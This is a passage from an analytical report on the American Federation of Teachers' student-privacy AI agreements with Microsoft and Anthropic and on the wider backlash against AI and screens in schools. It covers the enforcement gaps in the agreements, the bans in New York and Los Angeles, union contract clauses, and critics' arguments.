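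The audits are mostly certifications that Microsoft arranges with outside firms, and it already held several of them when it signed the agreement. The academy can ask to see the audit reports and can review records of how Microsoft uses the safety exception, but the agreement does not give the union a general right to send in its own inspectors.

Microsoft has committed to fund the fairness study within 12 months, but the academy or a university chooses the researchers, and Microsoft cannot edit or delay what they publish. In July, AFT delegates had called for a research consortium with no industry funding. Two months later, the union accepted industry money for research, with strict rules to keep the funder from influencing it. This is a sensible compromise, and similar rules might have made the academy's own funding easier to defend.

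Parts of the text look hastily written. One clause requires Microsoft to report breaches for as long as it holds a district's data, even after the agreement ends. Another ends that duty after two years at most. If a hacker stole a student's records after Microsoft had kept them for three years, Microsoft would have to report the breach under the first clause but not the second.

### Which schools and products are covered

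Smith said the protections would take effect automatically for every district on November 1, Gioino reported. The agreement requires only that Microsoft offer the terms to any district that asks, and the principles apply only to customers that have "opted in". Microsoft wrote in its fact sheet on the National Academy for AI Instruction's standard that districts "can add" the terms to their contracts without renegotiating or waiting for a renewal. Microsoft can do more than the agreement requires, but a district that wants to be able to enforce the terms should ask for them in writing.

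The agreement also covers only AI products or features designed and marketed mainly for education. An educational feature inside a general product can evidently count, since the speaking tools that needed an exemption are features of PowerPoint and Teams. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) therefore goes a little too far in saying that the agreement excludes Microsoft 365, Copilot, Teams and Azure, "the products schools use every day".

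The criticism is probably right about ordinary Copilot, though, and this is a serious gap. The Wichita teachers the union praised in 2024 used Copilot to plan for students with special needs. If their district has the general version, the standard might not cover some of the most sensitive information a school handles.

### Who can enforce it

If Microsoft used sixth-graders' essays to train a model, a district that had added the terms could demand that Microsoft fix the breach, end the contract if it did not, and seek damages, though the contract might cap the amount. In a district that never asked for the terms, Microsoft would not have broken the standard, and the district would have to rely on its older contract and state law. Parents in either district probably could not sue under the agreement.

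The academy can enforce the standard too, but usually slowly. It has to consult Microsoft and allow a reasonable time for repairs, and it cannot expel the company for unfinished repairs alone while Microsoft is working on them diligently. An expelled company must stop advertising that it meets the standard and disclose the expulsion on its website. In an emergency, such as continuing misuse of student data, the academy, the AFT or a district can go straight to court for an order to stop it.

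The agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and Microsoft can leave earlier with 60 days' notice. If it ended, districts that had already added the terms would presumably keep them until their own contracts ended.

Josh Golin, who directs Fairplay, objected that the union had left schools to enforce the rules, "which they are not in a position to do". He wanted laws that state attorneys general and families could enforce, Common Dreams reported. His criticism is fair, because a large city has lawyers who can read 31 pages and argue with Microsoft, but a rural district with 400 students may not know that it has to ask. A state law would protect both without either having to act.

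### The Anthropic agreement

*Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that the union announced its agreement with Anthropic on November 10 and that it took effect that day. Anthropic may use student and educator information only for authorized educational purposes, and may not sell student data or use it for targeted advertising. Schools decide how long the company keeps the data. Educators remain responsible for important decisions about students, and Anthropic must explain in plain language what its products do, what data they collect and what their limitations are.

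Anthropic signed a version of the same standard. Its contract with the National Academy for AI Instruction has the same definitions, two-year term and ban on training as Microsoft's, and the academy can likewise end Anthropic's participation if the company does not fix a serious breach.

Anthropic's coverage seems better than Microsoft's in one respect. The AFT says the standard applies automatically to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, a version of its chatbot for educators. The union says this makes the rules enforceable in "thousands" of schools, but it does not appear to have published a list. But the contract also includes the clause under which districts ask for the terms, so a cautious district would still get confirmation in writing.

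Teachers who sign up by themselves have less protection. Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in July 2026 as a free product for individual teachers. It also offers a free version to schools and districts, announced in *Claude for Teachers, now available for schools and districts*. The standard covers products used under an agreement between the company and an "educational entity", which a teacher with her own account probably is not. Anthropic promises not to train its models on individual teachers' chats and files either, but the union's contract may give them no way to enforce this.

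A teacher who uploads student work through her own account may also violate FERPA if her district hasn't approved it. Anthropic had designed the product to comply with that law, but clarified in August that this risk remained, Sparks reported. A commentary published by NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, had already criticized Anthropic for encouraging teachers to upload class lists, attendance records and diagnostic data. The union's agreement makes it safer for a district to approve such uploads, but does not replace the district's approval.

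Anthropic's own terms look stricter than the standard on data deletion. Anthropic tells districts that it will delete their data within 30 days if they stop using Claude, unless the law requires it to keep the data. Microsoft's agreement allows 180 days after a district orders a deletion.

### Where OpenAI stands

OpenAI does not appear to have signed. In September Weingarten said both OpenAI and Anthropic had "expressed willingness" to make such an agreement and she hoped they would sign soon. OpenAI did not respond to Gioino's request for comment. Anthropic signed two months later, and there seems to be no public information since then on OpenAI's position.

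The Microsoft agreement uses one of OpenAI's services as an example of a product that stores no conversations, so the union evidently expected OpenAI to take part. OpenAI's absence matters because ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot, and the company has offered American teachers a free version since November 2025.

Under the standard, companies that cannot meet the requirements "are not eligible to serve the Academy". OpenAI, the academy's second-largest funder, has pledged computing access and engineering help as well as cash. On a strict reading, the academy could teach about OpenAI's products but should not use them for its courses until the company signs. The union has not publicly explained how it applies the rule to OpenAI.

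### Chatbots for young children

Neither company agreed to keep its products out of elementary schools. Microsoft has to let districts turn its AI products on or off by grade, age and purpose, with stricter settings available for children under 13. So a district could give second-graders a chatbot and still comply with the standard. The form that the academy and a supplier fill in has a space for the grade levels of the students who will use the product.

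Golin complained that the agreement avoids "the most important question of all", whether students should use AI at school. Weingarten addressed that question separately on the day the union announced the Microsoft agreement, saying she supported the temporary bans on student-facing AI in New York City and Los Angeles, K-12 Dive reported. Michael Mulgrew of the UFT said that trained teachers should examine the products before New York considered lifting its ban.

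The union can consistently support both a ban and safety rules, because many districts will ignore its advice about elementary schools, and students there will still need privacy. Similarly, someone who thinks 15-year-olds should not drive can still want every car to have seat belts, since some states let 15-year-olds drive.

Still, the union could have asked for more. Microsoft agreed that AI features that act on a student's behalf outside its own systems, for example by sending a message, must stay off unless an administrator turns them on. The same rule could have applied to every chatbot for children below sixth grade. Districts could still have allowed the chatbots, but only by choosing to turn them on. It is unclear whether the union proposed this. Microsoft would have had good reason to resist, because the rule would have reduced its number of users, which most of the privacy terms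 do not.

This question barely applies to Anthropic for now, because Claude for Teachers is for adults. The standard would also cover a student version if Anthropic made one for schools, but the terms the standard shares with Microsoft's agreement would not bar eight-year-olds from using it.

### Winning terms or certifying funders

The union credits the agreements to its decision to work with the companies. "Anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list," Weingarten said in September. Mulgrew said districts could now end contracts and seek damages from companies that break the rules.

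The World Socialist Web Site, which is generally hostile to union leaders, described the Microsoft agreement as a pact with a company that "bankrolls" the academy. It complained that the protections expire in two years, that districts get them only on request, and that no educators in the union voted on the text or were consulted. The protections do expire in two years, except for a few duties that outlast the agreement, and districts do have to request them. The union does not appear to have held a vote, but it is hard to know whom its negotiators consulted.

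The site was less fair in claiming that the rules against using AI to grade, discipline or monitor students apply only to teachers. The academy did promise to teach educators not to use AI for automated grading or discipline, and Microsoft has no duty to stop them. But Microsoft must separately allow human review of AI decisions, and it may not track students' behavior without a district's approval. The union did not agree to punish anyone, so it is an exaggeration to accuse it of policing its own members for the company.

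How much the union achieved depends on what the companies would have done anyway. Microsoft wrote in its fact sheet that the commitments "reflect principles Microsoft has long championed", which suggests it did not have to change much. Anthropic had promised in July not to train its models on teachers' conversations. These statements are hard to reconcile with Weingarten's explanation that the companies were slow to sign because they would have to change their products. The companies may have made real changes and preferred not to advertise them, or the lawyers may have been arguing mostly about liability.

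Even if the products barely changed, a promise in a contract is worth more than one on a website, because a company can change its website at any time. Microsoft also accepted some obligations that look new, such as paying for the fairness study. Working with Microsoft therefore seems to have given the union some influence, though perhaps not much.

But the union is also certifying products. The academy calls its standard "a seal of excellence", and both companies that have received the seal fund the academy. Google, whose products are already common in schools, does not fund the academy and does not appear to have signed. A school board comparing Google's AI with Microsoft's might reasonably prefer Microsoft's because of the seal, which is hard to reconcile with the union's promise not to endorse a particular company.

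Weingarten also praised Anthropic before the binding terms were in place. When the company launched Claude for Teachers, about four months before the agreement, she said the union had been working with it on a gold standard of "industry best practices", according to EdSurge's *Anthropic Introduces Claude for Teachers*. The NEPC commentary mocked her for this, with some reason, because teachers could easily have assumed from her words that the company already met the standard.

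Microsoft has agreed to defend the academy and the AFT, and to pay any damages, if a district sues either of them over harm from a covered product. This is a normal request from a union that has no control over the software. It also means the union would lose little money if it certified a bad product, although its reputation would suffer.

The union's main reply to critics is that nobody else was setting safeguards. Its leaders have also called for government action. Weingarten told reporters in November that she hoped to see the agreements' safeguards "embedded in law", and in her September column, AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), she urged officials to make safety as important as innovation. The union published the agreements, unlike its funding contracts with the same companies, so critics can check its claims against the text.

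That is a good reason to have a contract, but not a reason for the academy to enforce it. If Microsoft broke the rules, the academy would have to confront its largest funder, and it might prefer to give the company more time. The union could reduce this problem by paying an independent body to check compliance or by raising the academy's money elsewhere. Microsoft's agreement comes up for renewal in September 2028, when the company will still have nearly two years of payments to the academy remaining.

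## The wider backlash and the responses to the plan

Microsoft's agreement with the union let each school district decide whether young children should use its chatbots. By the time the union announced the agreement, the country's two largest districts had decided against such use for at least a year. On September 2, 2026, New York City banned student use of generative AI through eighth grade, and Los Angeles officials revealed that they had stopped students of all ages from using it on school devices. Both policies resemble the plan Weingarten announced in May, but they followed campaigns that parents had begun before her speech.

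### What was happening before the speech

By May 27, at least 38 states had restricted or banned phones in schools, according to Sparks, so on phones Weingarten was backing something most states had already done.

The movement against classroom devices was newer. Earlier in 2026, Utah set substantial limits on screen time, especially in the early grades, and barred schools from using AI to grade students' work (Klein, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, 2026). On April 21, the Los Angeles school board voted unanimously to end device use through first grade, set time limits for every higher grade, and stop students from choosing their own YouTube videos. Schools Beyond Screens, a group of parents and teachers, had pressed for these changes for more than a year (Jones and Beam, *In Pivot, Teachers Union Pitches 'Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On' Plan*,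 2026). One Los Angeles teacher, whose school requires laptops for some activities, told Spotlight PA (2026) that her sixth-graders choose every day between listening to her and Minecraft.

Campaigners had also opposed AI itself. On March 24, New York City published guidance that allowed some AI use, and the AI Moratorium Coalition (2026), which includes parent groups and the MORE caucus of the teachers' union, rejected it the same day. On April 16, the child-safety group Fairplay called for a five-year pause on all student-facing generative AI from prekindergarten through 12th grade. According to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026), 120 organizations and 142 experts in the United States and Canada signed the statement. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories wanted a permanent ban on any product that failed safety testing during the pause.

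Weingarten was already using her slogan two days before the Los Angeles vote. In a column dated April 19, *The technology trap* (2026), she wrote that teachers and parents were "leading the way" toward what she called "devices down, eyes up, hands on" learning. She was therefore not simply reacting to the vote, but the Los Angeles campaign was much older than her slogan.

The union clearly followed others on phones and screens. Weingarten spoke about AI in elementary schools before either of the two big districts acted, but after Fairplay had asked for considerably more. She was early mainly compared with other national union leaders and officials who run schools.

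Polls give only a rough idea of how much support she had. In an NPR/Ipsos poll, 55% of teachers said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, 54% said it makes critical thinking harder to develop, and 57% said it makes it harder to tell what students know, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). The answers show that many teachers are worried, but a teacher could agree with all three statements and still want second-graders to have an AI reading tutor.

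The evidence about parents is weaker. Nicki Petrossi, who co-founded a group that campaigns on school technology, told Axios that "you won't find a parent who's not concerned about this", but that is her impression. Los Angeles officials received comments from nearly 19,000 people on their screen policy, most often about focus and attention (Dale and Yu, 2026), though people who dislike screens were probably more likely to comment.

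### New York and Los Angeles

The New York City policy covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the system's enrollment, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). It bans companion chatbots in every grade and ends the use of individual devices through second grade. It also recommends at most 30 minutes of screen time a day in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. The city is turning off the AI in about 38 products, including the reading tutor Amira, and dropping any product whose AI it cannot turn off.

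The city's policy went further than Weingarten's plan by including middle schools, but unlike hers, it had an end date. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said the city would extend or amend the policy after a year, depending on the results. He declined to adopt the two-year moratorium that parents and advocates had sought.

Officials will find it hard to learn much about young children from that year. The city is testing five AI programs, but only in high schools, with at most 50,000 students and for short periods. Students will use one of them, a writing program called Quill, for no more than 15 minutes a week. For younger students, officials could at best compare scores before and after the ban. That comparison would have the same weakness as Horvath's graphs, because many other things change from year to year.

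Senior administrators imposed the Los Angeles moratorium on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's screen-time policy, as Blume reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (2026). Board members learned of it at a committee meeting, as did parents who had come to demand one. The moratorium applies only to the district's devices, and the district has no policy yet on what students do with their own.

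Both districts had blocked ChatGPT before. Los Angeles did so in December 2022, a month before New York's short-lived block, but was considering a looser policy by the following August, according to Tech Policy Press. The new bans may last longer because organized parents now support them. They are also harder to carry out because companies have built AI into ordinary school software. Google's Gemini, for example, can appear when a student runs a search on a school Chromebook, Axios reported.

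In her June 21 column, Weingarten wrote that some districts had "invoked" her plan as a reason for change, but she did not name them. The New York press release does not mention the plan. At the press conference, a reporter asked why the local union was absent, and Mamdani replied that Weingarten had issued a statement of support that morning (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, transcript, 2026). The Los Angeles administrators were carrying out a policy that began with the April vote. The plan may have made it easier for officials to act, knowing that a national union leader would not attack them, but no source shows that it changed what either district did.

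The United Federation of Teachers (UFT), the AFT's New York City affiliate, was less enthusiastic than Weingarten. Its president, Michael Mulgrew, said the limits on devices made sense but that the AI policy "leaves many questions unanswered", according to the UFT. He wanted the city to demand safeguards from suppliers first, so that schools would not have to work out for themselves whether a product was allowed.

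### What unions have put in contracts

Weingarten also wrote in June that union leaders planned to use her plan in bargaining. The best-documented contract on AI is older than the plan. Teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, reached a tentative deal by mid-August 2025, according to the St. Paul Union Advocate's *St. Paul educators reach tentative deal, shift focus to levy campaign* (2025). They drew on contract language from the AFT, some of it based on the AFT's 2024 guardrails.

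The St. Paul local first proposed that the district not "eliminate or reduce the positions, hours or compensation" of its members because of AI. According to the AFT's *Bargaining for the future*, the local settled for a promise not to eliminate members as an "immediate and foreseeable result" of adopting AI. If a reading specialist retires, the district can still leave the job empty and buy software. The local's president, Leah VanDassor, called this "not great" but a start.

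Other, stronger clauses require the district to involve teachers directly in choosing and assessing AI tools, and bar it from disciplining, transferring or declining to renew a teacher based solely on data that AI generates. A principal can still use an AI rating alongside other evidence. VanDassor's complaint about the district's phonics program shows why members wanted a say. Teachers have to enter spelling-test results into an AI tool, which groups the students and suggests lessons, and one member told her, "Well, that's my job."

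San Francisco's teachers had also reached a tentative agreement on AI by February 2026, according to the district (SFUSD, 2026). Their union was one of the AFT affiliates that had opposed the companies' money.

The AFT's Detroit local reached a deal on June 18, three weeks after the speech. BridgeDetroit reported that the contract lets teachers use AI to plan lessons or draft messages, but not to decide grades, discipline or the content of a disabled student's education plan. The district must also publish a list of approved AI tools every year. The reported terms offer useful protection, but none of them keeps AI away from young children. The Detroit and St. Paul clauses mostly concern teachers' jobs and judgment, so they match what affiliates asked for at the convention much more closely than they match the first two points of Weingarten's plan.

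### Other teachers' unions

New York's state federation, NYSUT, which belongs to both national unions, moved fastest. Four days after the speech, it announced a resolution in which its 82-member board called for limits on screens and student-facing AI, especially for the youngest children (NYSUT, 2026).

The National Education Association was more cautious. At its July assembly, delegates backed a ban on students' phones for the whole school day, with exceptions for needs such as disability. But they sent a committee two proposals similar to Weingarten's plan, according to the assembly's official newspaper, *ratoday* (2026). One would have ended individual device use through second grade, including for online tests. The other would have banned student-facing AI through second grade, required educators to supervise it in every grade, and barred companion chatbots for children under 16.

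The second proposal describes companion chatbots in nearly the same words as Weingarten's plan, so its sponsors had almost certainly read hers. It was milder than her plan on AI, since it would have let third-graders use an educational chatbot under supervision. The sponsors also wanted to delete a passage in the NEA's policy that favors teaching AI literacy at all levels. The NEA may still adopt some of this, because sending a proposal to a committee does not reject it.

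Delegates seem to have worried more about what AI could do to teachers. *Teachers’ Union Approves New Fund to Help Immigrant Teachers* (Sparks, 2026) reports that much of the discussion was about fake videos and audio that could ruin a teacher's reputation. The delegates voted for model policies to protect staff and students from punishment over such fakes.

The Massachusetts Teachers Association, an NEA affiliate that represents 117,000 educators, is much more hostile to AI. In its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit*, the union opposes any use of AI in public schools until people know much more about the harm it could do, and calls AI literacy "a Trojan Horse" that technology companies and privatizers can use to get into schools.

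Its formal demand, a moratorium on student-facing generative AI from prekindergarten through 12th grade, is narrower than that slogan. Locals can also choose how much to ask for. One of the toolkit's three sample resolutions for school boards sets rules for approving AI without a moratorium. The toolkit also includes material from the Somerville local, which demanded an immediate pause on all generative AI, including teachers' own use, until the two sides had agreed on contract language.

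| Who | Classroom devices | Student-facing AI | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFT | None through second grade | None in elementary school, supervised use afterward | No end date |
| New York City | No individual devices through second grade, recommended limits through eighth | No generative AI through eighth grade | One school year |
| Los Angeles | None through first grade, limits in all higher grades | No generative AI on district devices in any grade | The 2026–27 school year for AI |
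| Proposals to the NEA | No individual devices through second grade | None through second grade, supervised use afterward | Not adopted |
| Massachusetts Teachers Association | No set limit | No generative AI in any grade | Until schools understand the risks |
| Fairplay | Not covered | No generative AI in any grade | Five years |

### The case that the AFT goes too far

Lisa Nielsen, a longtime public school educator, gave the fullest reply to the plan, in Tech & Learning's *Devices Down Is the Wrong Goal*. She supports much of the plan, including projects, privacy rules and independent research. But she argues that the obstacle to active learning is passive learning, which can also happen on paper. A dull worksheet is equally dull on paper and on a Chromebook, she argues, so removing the Chromebook may make the classroom quieter without making learning more active.

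Her most serious objection concerns students who need technology to take part. Some children read, write or translate better with a device but have no formal diagnosis. Banning screens except for special needs would also make the one child with a tablet conspicuous. Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's schools, told Axios that technology has many benefits for disabled students and those learning English, and that schools "shouldn't throw that out".

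The union can point to the exception for compelling reasons in its screen ban, but New York City has a better answer because it also wrote exceptions into its AI rules. The city's restrictions apply only to generative AI and exempt assistive technology in a disabled student's official plan, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. A student with cerebral palsy who types by moving her eyes can do so for as long as she needs. The city also allows translation tools for students learning English, whom Weingarten's plan does not mention. Jo Anne Simon, a state legislator who once taught deaf students, supported the policy and praised these exceptions.

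That largely solves the problem for children with a formal plan. A six-year-old with an undiagnosed reading difficulty would still have to wait, and Nielsen's point about stigma still applies. Schools could reduce both problems by letting a teacher approve a tool for a few weeks while the school assesses the child.

Another objection is that bans widen the gap between rich and poor. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that New York's policy felt like a "knee-jerk reaction". Wealthier children would learn to use AI at home, he said, while "the poor kids in New York City will be the ones who will suffer". Nielsen makes the same argument against the AFT's plan.

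Brizard was objecting to a policy that keeps most students from AI until high school. Under Weingarten's plan, they could start in sixth grade with a teacher, which leaves plenty of time to learn. Chatbots will also have changed a great deal by the time a third-grader looks for a job. Jones and Beam point to an older, opposite worry that poorer children would grow up with screens while rich families paid for human attention. Brizard's objection is stronger if AI tutoring works well for young children, because rich families could then buy it while poor families would depend on schools, but the evidence so far does not show that it does.

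Nielsen also thinks children should learn about AI before they use it alone, writing that "avoidance is not preparation." But elementary teachers can prepare them with printed examples of a chatbot's mistakes. It is less clear whether schools will make time for this. New York requires two 45-minute lessons a year for high school students, which is very little for a technology that many of them use every week.

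Lina Eroh, who works for a foundation that supports education groups, including some that use AI, worries that schools will treat all technology alike. In *Is the Backlash Against Tech in Schools Going Too Far?* (2026), she warns that a district that removes Chromebooks from elementary schools could lose a virtual tutoring program for struggling readers. This is a good objection to the union's screen ban in particular. A first-grader who reads aloud to a human tutor over video is using a screen to get the kind of attention Weingarten wants for her.

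The best reply to Eroh is a study she cites herself, in which only one in five education products showed any evidence of impact. If most products are unproven, a school does better to start with none and add the few that work than to buy many and remove the failures later. But this approach would help the first-grader only if the union accepted a good tutoring program as a compelling reason to use a screen.

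Some of Nielsen's criticism applies more to the slogan than to the plan. She argues that students training for careers in health care or design need modern tools, but Weingarten proposed no general limit on devices after second grade, so a high school design class could use computers all day.

The technology industry's public response in New York was mild. Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC, credited the city with listening to all sides and joined the panel that will review the policy. She asked for more AI time in high school career programs and for safe, age-appropriate learning "even at younger grades". The White House was harsher but said less about the plan. A spokesperson called Weingarten "the last person" who should advise on students, citing the union's position on reopening schools during the pandemic, according to Piedmont Exedra's *National teachers union president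 calls for screen bans, AI limits in schools*. The union's position on reopening is not a reason to oppose screen limits, which the same administration's Surgeon General's office had recommended in May.

### The case that it does not go far enough

The proposals from Fairplay and the Massachusetts union would protect teenagers as well as young children, so they fit the research on cognitive offloading better than the AFT's age limits do.

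Mamdani defended New York's high school pilots by saying that a six-year-old is too young to use a stove, but a 16-year-old is old enough to learn. Teenagers will use AI whatever their schools decide, so it helps if an adult shows them how. This is a good argument for lessons about AI, but a weaker one for using a chatbot in algebra class, where students need to learn the algebra themselves.

For young children, Fairplay's pause is in one respect less strict than the union's ban, because it would end after five years. It also gives companies a test to pass, while Weingarten set neither a date nor a condition for lifting her ban. Few of today's AI products will still exist in their present form in five years, but a school system that waits can at least learn from school systems that use AI sooner.

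Weingarten's plan also lacks even recommended limits on screen time after second grade. A fourth-grader could spend three hours a day on a math game, provided that it did not use AI. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, complained to Klein that the city's limits for older children are "only easily ignored recommendations". Los Angeles has firmer limits of 60 minutes a day in grades 2 to 5 and 120 minutes in middle and high school, including homework, according to K-12 Dive.

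The objection to time limits is that minutes are a crude measure. An hour spent writing a story counts the same as an hour of cartoons, and a teacher who has used up the allowed time on a research project cannot let her students type up the results. Weingarten would leave such choices to teachers, which is reasonable if they are free to choose. The Los Angeles teacher who was competing with Minecraft was not entirely free, because her school required her to use laptops.

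Jones and Beam, who study family technology policy at Georgetown University, noticed that parents are missing from the ten points. Weingarten said in her speech that parents should have a "real say", but did not propose that schools ask for their consent or let them refuse a product for their child. In July, delegates backed a right to refuse untested AI, but only for workers.

Weingarten could reply that a teacher cannot easily run a class if every family chooses different software, and that parents can instead influence the rules for everyone. In Los Angeles they did so through an elected school board. Parents have less power in New York, where the mayor controls the schools. Keri Rodrigues, president of a national parents' group, told Klein that parents there "were promised a voice and got a policy handed to them after the fact."
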